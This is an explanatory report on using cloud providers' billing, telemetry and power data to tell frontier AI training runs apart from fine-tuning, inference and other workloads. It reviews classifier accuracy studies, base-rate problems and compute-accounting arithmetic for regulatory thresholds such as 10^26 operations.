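# Cloud compute use as a signal for AI regulation: telling frontier training from other AI uses

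## What can a cloud provider see of its customers' AI work?

Cloud providers rent out computing hardware that customers use over a network. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle are among the largest. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rent from them on a huge scale because training an advanced model takes more computing power, on more chips at once, than most other work. Researchers and governments have therefore considered using providers' records to help enforce rules on AI. They are mostly interested in frontier training, which is the training of a general-purpose model at or near the largest scale of its time. A regulator can describe such training by its compute, the computing power it uses, which is usually measured in operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition, and a common legal threshold is 10^26 operations. Most AI work uses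 far less compute, such as when a shop recommends products to its visitors or a bank adapts a small model to sort its mail, but these customers routinely use the same kinds of chips.

### Chips, clusters and rented hours

Those chips are accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, which perform many simple calculations in parallel. AI models mostly multiply large grids of numbers, which an accelerator does much faster than a general-purpose processor. Accelerators sit in servers, or nodes, alongside ordinary processors and storage. A cluster is a group of nodes joined by fast links so they can share one task, and a data center is the building that houses, powers and cools them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced a server with eight accelerators in *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances powered by NVIDIA B200 GPUs now generally available* (2025). Customers can link these servers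 into clusters of tens of thousands.

Customers can rent this hardware by the hour. In mid-2026 an H100 in AWS's US regions cost $5.19 an hour and a newer B300 usually $14.04, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. The price list includes a sample bill for a customer who reserves four eight-chip servers in Ohio for 48 hours and shuts them down an hour early. The bill shows the server type, the operating system, and the server-hours reserved (192) and used (188), but not what the 32 chips computed.

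According to its user guide, *Capacity Blocks for ML*, AWS limits short-term reservations of this kind to 256 servers per customer organization on any one date, or 2,048 accelerators in eight-chip servers. The leading developers use hundreds of times as much, and OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute under long-term contracts. A provider that has negotiated such a contract knows who the customer is before it looks at any usage data.

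### The stages of a model's life

AI developers use rented chips for several kinds of work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud providers could do for regulators, divides a model's life into four stages. In the design stage, researchers experiment with different architectures, algorithms and datasets. In the training stage, the model learns from a very large dataset. Developers then refine the trained model with further training on less data, often called fine-tuning. In the last stage, deployment, the finished model produces answers or predictions, a process known as inference.

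The final training run, which produces the released model, takes up a small part of a developer's research and development compute budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this spending at three developers. Final runs took about 10% of it at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, also Chinese. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These figures are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of computing operations, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

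Final training runs make up an even smaller share of compute once inference is counted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's 2025 compute was split about evenly between research and inference. If final runs still took a tenth of the research half, they used about a twentieth of OpenAI's total. So even when the customer is a frontier developer, most of the activity on a provider's machines is not the run that a legal threshold is meant to catch. Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), developers increasingly improve results by using more compute when a model answers.

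### Why regulators turned to cloud providers

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argued that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Nobody can discreetly acquire and run tens of thousands of advanced chips, whereas a developer can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost. Chips are also physical goods that a supplier can withhold, and their number and speed are measurable. Few companies make them or own them in quantity, and ownership has become more concentrated since the essay appeared. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

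Virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to their cloud partners, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Cloud providers can therefore give regulators a second source of information about some of the most important developers. Without it, regulators depend largely on what developers report about themselves. Heim and colleagues doubt that such reports will stay reliable as the incentives to obscure them grow, and they compare cloud providers with banks, which keep records on their customers and check identities on behalf of the state.

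Comparing cloud providers to banks works less well when the provider and the customer are the same firm. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI get most or all of their compute from their parent companies. Together, these three had slightly more than half of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025, based on the sum of Epoch AI's central estimates, though the margins of error are wide. Heim and colleagues count the parent companies as providers, so that a firm could not escape the rules by labelling its use internal. The firm would then be reporting on itself, and they accept that it has a strong incentive to misreport. They suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspection.

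A cloud provider may not see all the computing a customer rents, because its records cover only its own machines. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others, and Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and several more.

### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers. As securers, providers protect models, training data and trade secrets from theft, using guards and locks as well as firewalls. Large providers already do much of this. Heim and colleagues consider the usual protection good enough against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly too weak against state-backed hackers.

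Record keeping means retaining selected facts about who used which hardware and when. It takes little extra work because providers already need most of these facts to bill customers and keep machines running. A regulator could use the records to follow trends in AI development, trace responsibility after an accident, or study environmental impact. The paper treats record keeping as separate from reporting, since in many cases a provider would hold the records and hand them over only when a law or a warrant required it.

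As a verifier, the provider checks what a customer has declared. For example, if a developer says it used its cluster to train several small models, each below a legal threshold, the provider can compare that statement with the pattern of use and report a mismatch to the authorities. The last role is enforcement, which means cutting off or limiting access. Providers can already close an account at will, but to block a particular model, they would have to look inside the customer's work to recognize it.

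The paper's case study was a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The technical analysis does not depend on the order, but the legal duties that the paper was meant to build on are gone.

### Five kinds of data

What a provider can do in the last three roles depends on what it can see. Heim and colleagues sort the information visible to providers into five categories, based on providers' published privacy policies and conversations with providers, including six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024. The sample is small, and no major provider publishes exactly how it meters its customers, but the companies' own documents broadly support this account.

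**Customer details** include names, billing addresses, payment data, and the IP addresses and times of logins. Providers already collect these. Google Cloud, for example, records names, contact details and job titles when an organization opens an account. These details help establish who the customer is, which is the starting point for the know-your-customer checks, already used in banking, that some governments want cloud providers to adopt. They reveal nothing about the work itself, and a customer can falsify many of them.

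**Billing records** show the type and number of machines a customer rented and the hours of use. Every provider has them, and customers can hardly tamper with them because the provider allocates the machines. They put an upper limit on how much computation a customer can have done, since chips of known speed can perform only so many operations in a given time. They also give a first hint of purpose. A customer who rents tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast shared network is much more likely to be training a large model than one who rents eight. But billing records don't show how the customer used that time. A month on the same cluster could have gone to one very large training run, fifty experiments, or serving a finished model to the public.

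**Cluster-level data** narrow that down. Providers monitor power consumption and the traffic between servers to keep the service healthy, and heavy traffic between two servers suggests that they are working on the same job. A cluster that serves a model to the public constantly exchanges data with the internet, whereas a training cluster mostly reads data stored nearby. Power readings may also help identify the type of work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97% accuracy in distinguishing training, inference and non-AI work using only the power draw of a single Nvidia H200. The measurements came from a special probe that took ten million readings a second, so the result does not carry over directly to a data center's routine monitoring. Customers can disguise patterns in cluster-level data, but this usually slows their work somewhat.

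**Node-level data** come from inside the server and include how busy an accelerator's cores are and how fast data move in and out of its memory. They allow a closer estimate of how many operations the chips actually performed, rather than how many they could have performed. Heim and colleagues found that some providers collect these data and that others could do so with existing tools. Such tools are now standard. NVIDIA's reference design for monitoring puts a small collecting program on every node, and Google Cloud's monitoring service provides readings of core activity, memory, power and data transfer when they are switched on for a cluster. On a "bare metal" server, however, the customer controls all the software, so the provider has only network data and other measurements from outside the machine. Collecting node-level data also raises a privacy concern, because some readings might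 reveal details of a customer's data without anyone opening a file.

**Code and data** include the program, the training dataset and the settings of the training run. From these, a provider could learn which data went into a model, what its architecture is, or whether the developer ran a promised safety test. Cloud services are designed so that providers do not normally collect any of this.

Contracts are one barrier to a provider seeing its customers' work. In its *Data Privacy FAQs*, AWS promises not to access customer content without the customer's agreement. Its definition of content covers software, data and the results customers compute from them, so it seems to include a trained model. AWS says it will disclose content only where the law or a binding government order requires it, and will first try to send the authority to the customer. It also makes an exception for preventing fraud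 and abuse. Encryption is another barrier, because customers can choose to hold the keys themselves. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep their work private, because a model and the code behind it may be their most valuable assets, and some providers compete with their own customers. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic while its own lab builds rival models.

Confidential computing might one day let a cloud provider verify specific facts about a customer's job without seeing the rest of it. Many recent processors, including the H100, contain a sealed area in which a program can run unseen. A customer could use it to prove, for example, that a job did not use a certain dataset. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that these methods had yet to be fully validated in commercial use.

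### What a useful signal would have to do

A regulator who wants to use these records needs a signal that detects frontier training without flagging routine use or requiring access to customers' code or data. Routine use accounts for a large share of AI compute. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Its later estimates support this. The five leading developers together used the equivalent of about 6 million H100s at the end of 2025, while Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million.

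Customer checks need a filter that picks out a few of a cloud provider's many customers and ignores the rest. Such a filter would rightly skip inference, experiments and product recommendations, but environmental monitoring has to count them because it needs a total.

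## Can frontier training be told apart from other uses of the same chips?

Training and inference load a chip in different patterns, and in tests researchers have used hardware readings to tell the two apart more than 95% of the time. Frontier training is harder to identify because a student training a small model on one chip produces much the same pattern, and a frontier run differs mainly in size. A provider would therefore need to know how much hardware a customer is using as well as what kind of work it is doing.

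### The arithmetic of training

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of words. For each token, the model uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. This is called the forward pass, and it is all that inference requires. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter to improve the model's predictions and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token for inference and about 6N for training. Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and for them N counts only that part.

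A model with 500 billion parameters needs about 10^12 operations per token for the forward pass and another 2 × 10^12 for the backward pass, so training takes about 3 × 10^12 operations per token. Training it on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations, which is the common legal threshold. Writing a 500-token answer with the finished model takes about 5 × 10^14 operations, not counting those needed to read the question. The training run therefore uses as many operations as about 200 billion such answers.

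Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that training always requires a backward pass, so it takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. A provider can't identify training from this difference alone, because it doesn't know how many tokens a customer has processed, and a busy chip can perform a similar number of operations per second in either case. But the provider may be able to observe the order in which the work happens.

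In each training step, the chips run forward and backward passes over a batch of text, exchange their results, and update the parameters. In a large run, every chip has to wait for the slowest one before the next step can begin. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), this produces a regular cycle that repeats about once a second, with high power while the chips compute and lower power while they communicate. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* identifies the update as the most recognizable part of training, because during it the chip mainly moves data in and out of memory and draws less power than during the two passes. Inference has no update. A server that answers users also works in small steps, but the mix of requests changes from one step to the next, so its power draw doesn't follow a regular cycle.

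Training requires chips to exchange a great deal of data. If several copies of the 500-billion-parameter model train side by side, they must combine their proposed changes to every parameter. At two bytes per parameter, each copy's changes take up about a terabyte at every step, whereas a written answer takes up a few thousand bytes. Scher and Thiergart (2024) base a proposal on this difference in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. An inspector could, for example, let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside, which would leave enough capacity for text answers but too little for joint training. They find this more promising than inferring what the chips are doing from outside measurements such as power, which they expect to be difficult. Their proposal is meant for a state determined to cheat, which would be a much tougher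 opponent than an ordinary cloud customer.

In 2024 Heim and colleagues listed what a provider should expect to see during a frontier run: tens of thousands of accelerators in fairly constant use, regular traffic within and between servers, and little traffic to or from the internet. They estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would occupy tens of thousands of H100s for about three months. The load is constant over hours and weeks but rises and falls within each training step. This is probably why *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), a survey of AI data centers and networks, describes power use as bursty in training and sustained in inference.

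### How other work compares

Most of these signs also appear in other kinds of work, but rarely all together. The table shows typical patterns, and individual customers can differ from them widely.

| Work | Chips on one task | Load over time | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Tens of thousands | High for weeks or months, with a regular cycle | Heavy and regular between servers, little to the internet |
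| Fine-tuning | Usually one to a few hundred | High for hours or days, with a regular cycle | Regular, among few servers |
| Inference | A few for each copy of the model, but sometimes very many copies | Follows demand from users | Constant requests and answers |
| Recommender systems | From a few to thousands | Frequent retraining alongside constant use | Many small lookups in large tables |
| Scientific computing | From one to thousands | High for hours or weeks | Often heavy and regular between servers |
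| Rendering | A few for each image | High until the batch is finished | Little between servers |

Inference resembles training most closely when a model reads a prompt. The model processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. It then writes the answer one token at a time, at a rate limited by memory speed. Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a single static measure, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory, could separate training from other work. In 101 of 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 (35%), the value fell within the range typical of training, and prompt reading by small language models matched training almost exactly. A classifier therefore has to follow the readings over time, because a single snapshot of how hard a chip is working is not enough.

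Fine-tuning goes through the same steps as frontier training, so the sequence of work on a chip does little to distinguish them. In the power model that Kimpson and colleagues adapted from earlier research, large training runs go through 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second and fine-tuning through 0.3 to 0.7. These ranges overlap, so a provider that sees 0.6 cycles a second could not tell from that rate which it was. The number of chips and the length of the run distinguish the two much better.

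Recommender systems choose which products or posts to show each visitor, using enormous tables with an entry for every user and item. A large shop or social network may retrain such a system every day on many accelerators. A classifier would be right to label this work as training, but the model can do little except rank items, and frontier rules are aimed at general-purpose systems.

Scientific computing can produce network traffic much like that of training. In a weather simulation, for example, each machine calculates its own part of the atmosphere, exchanges values with its neighbors, and calculates again. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. Heim and colleagues expect a provider could usually tell them apart by combining several kinds of readings. Rendering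 should be easier to recognize, since servers can compute separate images without exchanging much data.

### What the tests measured

Writers on AI regulation have cited an accuracy of 95% for workload classification, which means inferring from usage data what kind of task is running. The figure comes from a public challenge. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released records of 3,430 jobs that the organizers had run and labelled on a university cluster. Each server had two Nvidia V100s, accelerators several generations older than the H100. The jobs covered ten families of neural networks, and most trained networks for analyzing images. Entrants had to use one minute of chip readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, to identify which of 26 variants was running. The organizers' own best attempt was right 93% of the time.

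In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) raised this to more than 95% by summarizing the readings from a whole job instead of a single minute. But every labelled job was a training run, so the study tested whether classifiers could tell one network design from another, not whether they could tell training from inference or AI from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* nevertheless gives the 95% as accuracy in identifying AI training. The test may also have been easier than it looks. Weiss and colleagues had 19,481 records, one for each chip in each job, and they seem to have divided them into learning and test sets by record instead of by job, so records from the same job could have ended up in both sets.

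Heim and colleagues also cautioned that researchers had mostly produced the labelled data by running the jobs themselves, with more uniform software than real customers use and on only a few types of hardware. They thought a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether it is possible to tell if a chip is training a model, which matters more to regulators. They did 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop GPU to the B200, with at most eight chips in a server. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips. Once a second they collected nine readings that Nvidia chips provide as standard: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds,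 and data moving in and out. They split the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as averages and measures of repeating patterns. A random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, then labelled each window.

The classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of windows from runs that were not in its examples. It identified 98.9% of the windows of AI training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others (its false-positive rate). It did almost as well with five-second windows. When its examples covered eight of the nine chip models, its accuracy on ordinary work on the ninth was above 99%, which is encouraging for providers that keep adding new hardware. Its accuracy falls, however, when someone disguises training in a way that its examples did not include.

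Rahman and Tajdari's study covered a narrower range of workloads than a commercial cloud runs. They name several that are missing, including inference for many users at once, data processing and predictive analytics. Their list of workloads also has no recommender systems or reinforcement learning. The largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* supports the basic finding with a different instrument, a power probe on one H200. The 97% accuracy is based on 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The models had between 4 and 21 billion parameters, and the classifier had to recognize work on models it had not seen. Every recording of training contained at least one complete parameter update, which helped the classifier. The researchers then reduced the probe's readings from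 ten million a second to about 39,000 and lost little accuracy, but that is still far more than a data center's routine monitoring would normally collect.

A later test shows that such a classifier can fail badly on ordinary work missing from the examples it learned from. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two published versions of the H200 classifier, which had learned from different examples, to new recordings from one chip running a small model. One version mislabelled 100% of ordinary prompt-reading windows as training, and the other mislabelled 2.4%. The test was small and used a different recording set-up, but a provider choosing between the two versions could not have known in advance which one would fail.

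Evidence from working data centers is thinner, and much of it comes from engineers who plan power supplies. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left only about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, while inference left about 21%. Chips in a training run reach peak power together, whereas inference servers mostly peak at different times. These figures show a difference between whole groups of machines, but they don't give the chance of misjudging a particular customer.

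Public records are also available from real fleets, including one of 880,000 jobs at the Shanghai AI Lab over six months of 2023 and another of more than 44 million inference requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud over nine days. Such records are not always suitable for testing a classifier. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) used Azure request records to simulate training and inference on a shared pool of chips, but took energy figures from elsewhere because those records contained no power measurements.

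Kimpson and colleagues used simulation to test whether a power meter for a whole data center could detect training runs. Their method tracks the regular cycle in a training run's power use, even as the cycle speeds up or slows down. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it found at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, because less frequent readings blur the cycle or miss it. One job had nine-tenths of the simulated data center's AI computing power, so detection could be much harder in a building shared by many customers. Testing each five-minute period separately at a 1% false-alarm rate would also produce about three false alarms a day at a site that did no large-scale training. Because the method detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, other machinery with a similar cycle can set it off.

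### Why size has to come first

An accurate classifier can still produce mostly false alarms if frontier training is rare among the workloads it examines. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has 10,000 workloads, that five of them are frontier runs, and that Rahman and Tajdari's error rates apply to whole workloads. The classifier would probably flag all five frontier runs. It would also flag 3.06% of the other 9,995, or about 306, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

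The provider could first set aside every customer who rents too few chips for a frontier run. If that left 50 customers, including the five, the same classifier would wrongly flag one or two of the other 45, and about five of its six or seven alarms would be right. The improvement comes entirely from the share of frontier runs in the pool, which rises from 0.05% to 10%.

The same calculation works for any pool. If p is the share of frontier runs in the pool, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are right is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). When p is very small, most alarms are false unless f is even smaller. With five frontier runs among 10,000 workloads, f would have to fall to about 0.05%, roughly a sixtieth of the measured rate, for half of the alarms to be right.

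This example makes the classifier look more useful than it would be, because it assumes that none of the other workloads are training. In reality, many would be fine-tuning jobs or training runs for small models. If there were 2,000 of these, the classifier would correctly flag about 1,978 of them as training. It would also wrongly flag about 245 of the 7,995 workloads that are not training. The provider would have more than 2,200 alarms, including the five frontier runs. A better classifier would remove the 245 false alarms but not the 1,978, because those jobs are training and only their size distinguishes them from frontier training.

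The published error rate also applies to 30-second windows, and a day-long workload has 2,880 of them. At 3.06%, an ordinary inference job would produce about 88 false alarms a day. A provider could ignore isolated alarms and act only when the classifier labels most windows over several hours as training. That works well if the errors are random, but not if the classifier mislabels a certain kind of work every time, as it did with prompt reading in Kimpson's test. The alarms would then continue for as long as the work did.

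Heim and colleagues suggest a procedure that screens by size first. A provider would list the hardware set-ups that could train a frontier model at reasonable cost and speed. It would then collect labelled examples of work on those set-ups and use them to define the signs of training or to build a classifier. When a customer used one of the set-ups, the provider would confirm the customer's identity, ask what the hardware was for, and compare the answer with the readings. Staff would look further into unclear cases, which they could reasonably do for 50 customers but not for 10,000.

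A size filter can start from billing records, and it spares small customers from close monitoring. But the published error rates may not apply to the large customers it selects, who are likely to include operators of very large inference services, recommender systems and scientific simulations. The hardware tests covered little or nothing at that scale, so the 3.06% in the example of 50 customers is a guess, and the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

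### Where training and inference overlap

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to tell apart from inference, even when the developer isn't hiding anything. The model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics problems, and a program or another model scores the attempts. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful approaches more likely. For a language model, attempting a task mostly means generating text, which is inference.

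The earlier arithmetic gives a rough estimate of writing's share of the work. Writing a token takes about 2N operations, and learning from it takes about 6N. If the developer uses every attempt for learning, writing accounts for a quarter of the operations. If the developer learns from only one attempt in four, writing takes 8N operations for every 6N of learning, or 57% of the total. Writing's share of chip time can be larger, because chips usually perform fewer operations per second during writing than during learning. If they ran at a quarter of the speed during writing, it would take up 57% of the time in the first case and 84% in the second. These proportions are only illustrations, and they vary between projects.

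A developer may also use separate groups of machines to generate text and to train on it. The machines that generate text receive new parameters from time to time but otherwise behave much like machines serving a model to the public. A classifier could therefore label every chip correctly without showing that the two groups belong to one training run. To establish that, the provider would need to know how data moves between them. Scher and Thiergart focus on the initial training run, and note that future agreements may have to cover inference or the training that follows that run.

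Synthetic data poses a similar problem, and it already takes up part of developers' research budgets. One model generates text, and the developer later trains another model on it. Generating the text is inference by any technical test, and readings from the chips don't show whether the text will later be used for training.

Very large inference fleets can pass a size filter without training anything. In the example of the 500-billion-parameter model, 200 billion answers took as many operations as the whole training run. A service that gave two billion answers a day would reach that total in 100 days. Steady use is not a reliable sign of training either. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) models an inference data center whose average load is 92% of its peak. The profile is synthetic, and the load varies more over the day than at the training center modeled in the same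 work, but a meter would show heavy use around the clock at both.

Internet traffic helps to identify a public chatbot, but it is less useful when a model serves other programs in the same data center, for example by sorting a company's documents overnight. Some operators may also run training and inference on the same chips. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* simulates a shared pool in which inference has priority and other jobs, including training, use whatever capacity is left. A power meter on such a pool would record a mixture of jobs, and a chip could switch between training and inference several times a day.

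It is still uncertain whether the methods would work on a real frontier run, because the studies that separated training from inference on real chips used one server at a time, and a frontier run uses thousands. Those tests therefore lacked traffic between servers, which should be among the clearest signs of large-scale training. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain highly distinctive because their chips have to communicate so much. That is plausible, but large runs also differ from short tests in other ways. For example, they are interrupted when hardware fails and paused to save or evaluate the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists workload classification as an unsolved problem.

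Better tests would need labelled readings from frontier runs and from other very large workloads that might resemble them. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers with similar hardware could combine their data. Even so, there would be few examples of frontier training to learn from.

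## How is a customer's compute counted from cloud records?

To screen customers by size, a provider has to convert rented machine-hours into operations. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting, and it rests on one formula:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

The peak is a chip's maximum speed, as stated by its maker. Utilisation is the share of that speed a workload achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, gives a range of 20% to 60% for training language models. The European Commission uses the same formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it applies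 the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to model developers.

A provider knows from its own bills how many chips a customer used and for how many seconds. If the customer's cluster grows or shrinks, the provider can apply the formula to each period and add up the results. It can look up the chip's peak speed, although the right figure depends on how the customer uses the chip. Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers to get, because the provider has to assume or measure it.

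### Estimating from bills or from measurements

Heim and colleagues distinguish theoretical compute budgets from empirical ones. A theoretical budget assumes a utilisation rate, so a provider can calculate it from billing records and the chip's specification alone. An empirical budget uses measurements from the hardware. Chips count the instructions they carry out, though a provider may need the maker's software to read the counters. A provider can also estimate the number of operations from the data moving in and out of a chip's memory.

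A provider that can't access the software on a server can use power readings instead. These give a rougher estimate because power doesn't rise in proportion to speed, so the provider would have to calibrate them for each type of chip. Readings of how busy a chip is can also mislead, because a chip can be busy all day and still reach only a third of its peak speed. Erben and colleagues say that current tools can't divide a chip's utilisation between two programs that share it. They also warn against demanding a separate log for every chip, since a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. They suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster.

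Both methods give the customer's total compute. This is only an upper bound on the compute used for any one model, because the customer may have run several tasks. Workload classification can help divide the total among those tasks. Network records also help, because servers with no fast connection between them are unlikely to have worked on the same training run.

A theoretical budget is an upper bound only if the provider sets utilisation at 100%. With a realistic figure such as 34%, it is an estimate, and the customer's actual compute could be higher.

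### How many chips does 10^26 take?

Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. They give no peak speed with this estimate, and using the peak speed in the chip's specification gives a much lower number of H100s.

NVIDIA lists a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers for the H100 SXM, the version of the chip for servers with four or eight linked chips. This speed assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips half of a model's parameters because the developer has set them to zero. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high (NVIDIA, 2024). Ordinary "dense" training doesn't use sparsity, so the appropriate peak is about 989 trillion, which the European Commission (2025) also uses in a worked example.

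In 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, one chip performs 989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 operations, so it takes about 38,000 chips to reach 10^26. With 60,000 chips, the total would be about 1.6 × 10^26. The estimate of 60,000 would be right if utilisation were about 22%, or if the run lasted 57 days.

Both figures support the paper's main point that very few customers of any provider rent enough chips for such a run. But the difference matters to a provider choosing a cut-off. If it checked only customers with 60,000 chips or more, it would miss one with 40,000, who could reach 10^26 in 86 days.

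The answer also depends on the version of the chip and the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. The PCIe version of the H100, which fits into ordinary servers, is slower, and NVIDIA lists it at 1,513 trillion operations per second with sparsity, or about 756 trillion without. Halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's peak speed. The table shows how many H100s a customer would need to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days.

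| Case | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Utilisation | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SXM, 16-bit | 989 | 34% | 38,000 |
| SXM, 16-bit, low utilisation | 989 | 20% | 65,000 |
| SXM, 16-bit, high utilisation | 989 | 60% | 22,000 |
| PCIe, 16-bit | 756 | 34% | 50,000 |
| SXM, 8-bit | 1,979 | 34% | 19,000 |

Someone who overlooked the asterisk in the specification would also arrive at 19,000 chips, half the correct number for 16-bit training.

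Bills show which version of the chip a customer rented, but not which number format the customer used. The European Commission counts operations equally whatever their format, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training could reach a legal threshold in half the time on the same chips. Erben and colleagues also favor equal counting, noting that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. When work in several formats shares the same chips, they recommend using the peak speed for the smallest format, even though this may overstate the total.

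The European Commission lets developers choose their own method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider that assumed 34% utilisation would meet that standard only if the true figure lay between about 24% and 44%. With that estimate, the provider could easily tell a customer at 10^24 operations from one at 10^26, but couldn't tell whether a run had stopped at 9 × 10^25 or gone slightly over the threshold.

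Developers can check their own figures against the model's design, using the rule that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, according to Erben and colleagues. They compared hardware-based and design-based estimates for 23 models and found that the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that regulators require both estimates and use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the two differed by more than a factor of ten, that would be evidence that a developer had broken the rules. A cloud provider can't make the design-based estimate because it doesn't know the model's size or how many tokens the developer used.

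### Three customers

Suppose that three customers rent H100s from the same provider and all achieve 34% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

| Customer | H100s | Period | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up fine-tuning a model | 64 | One week | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Retailer running recommendations | 2,000 | One year | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Laboratory training a frontier model | 40,000 | 90 days | 1.05 × 10^26 |

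The start-up's compute is far below every threshold in common use. The lowest is probably 10^23 operations, where the European Commission starts to treat a model that generates text, speech, images or video as general-purpose.

The retailer's total exceeds 10^25 operations, the level above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose a systemic risk, but the retailer has not trained such a model. The total combines a year of running a system that chooses products for shoppers with a year of retraining it. If the retailer trained a new version every day and spent half its operations on training, each version would take about 3 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/300 of the threshold. The assumed utilisation may be too high for a recommender system, which spends much of its time looking things up in memory, but the retailer would pass 10^25 at any utilisation above 16%.

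The result also depends on the period counted. Over 90 days the retailer performs about 5 × 10^24 operations, below the 10^25 threshold. With no time limit, even the start-up would pass it if it kept its 64 chips running for about 15 years. A running total for each customer therefore needs a fixed period, such as the length of a typical large training run, which Erben and colleagues put at two to four months.

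The laboratory is the only one of the three that has trained a frontier model, and it passes 10^26 by about 5%. If its utilisation had been 32% instead of 34%, it would have stayed below the threshold. A provider working only from bills couldn't know whether the laboratory had crossed the threshold, but it could tell the regulator that this customer deserves a closer look.

### Measuring capacity instead

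A capacity threshold avoids the utilisation problem because it depends on how much computing power a customer can use at one time. US export controls measure chip speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP is the same. A provider can therefore calculate a customer's TPP without knowing which number format the customer uses.

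One threshold in US rules on rented chips is 12 million TPP, the combined TPP of about 760 H100s. At 34% utilisation, these chips would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. They would need about 15 months to reach 10^25 and more than 12 years to reach 10^26. The start-up has about 1 million TPP, which is below the threshold. The retailer has about 32 million and the laboratory about 630 million, so both are above it.

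Only the laboratory would exceed a threshold of 10^26 operations for training a single model. That is the right result for a rule on frontier training, but a provider can't apply the threshold without knowing which operations went into which model. The provider also has to wait for the operations to add up, whereas it knows a customer's capacity as soon as the customer reserves the chips.

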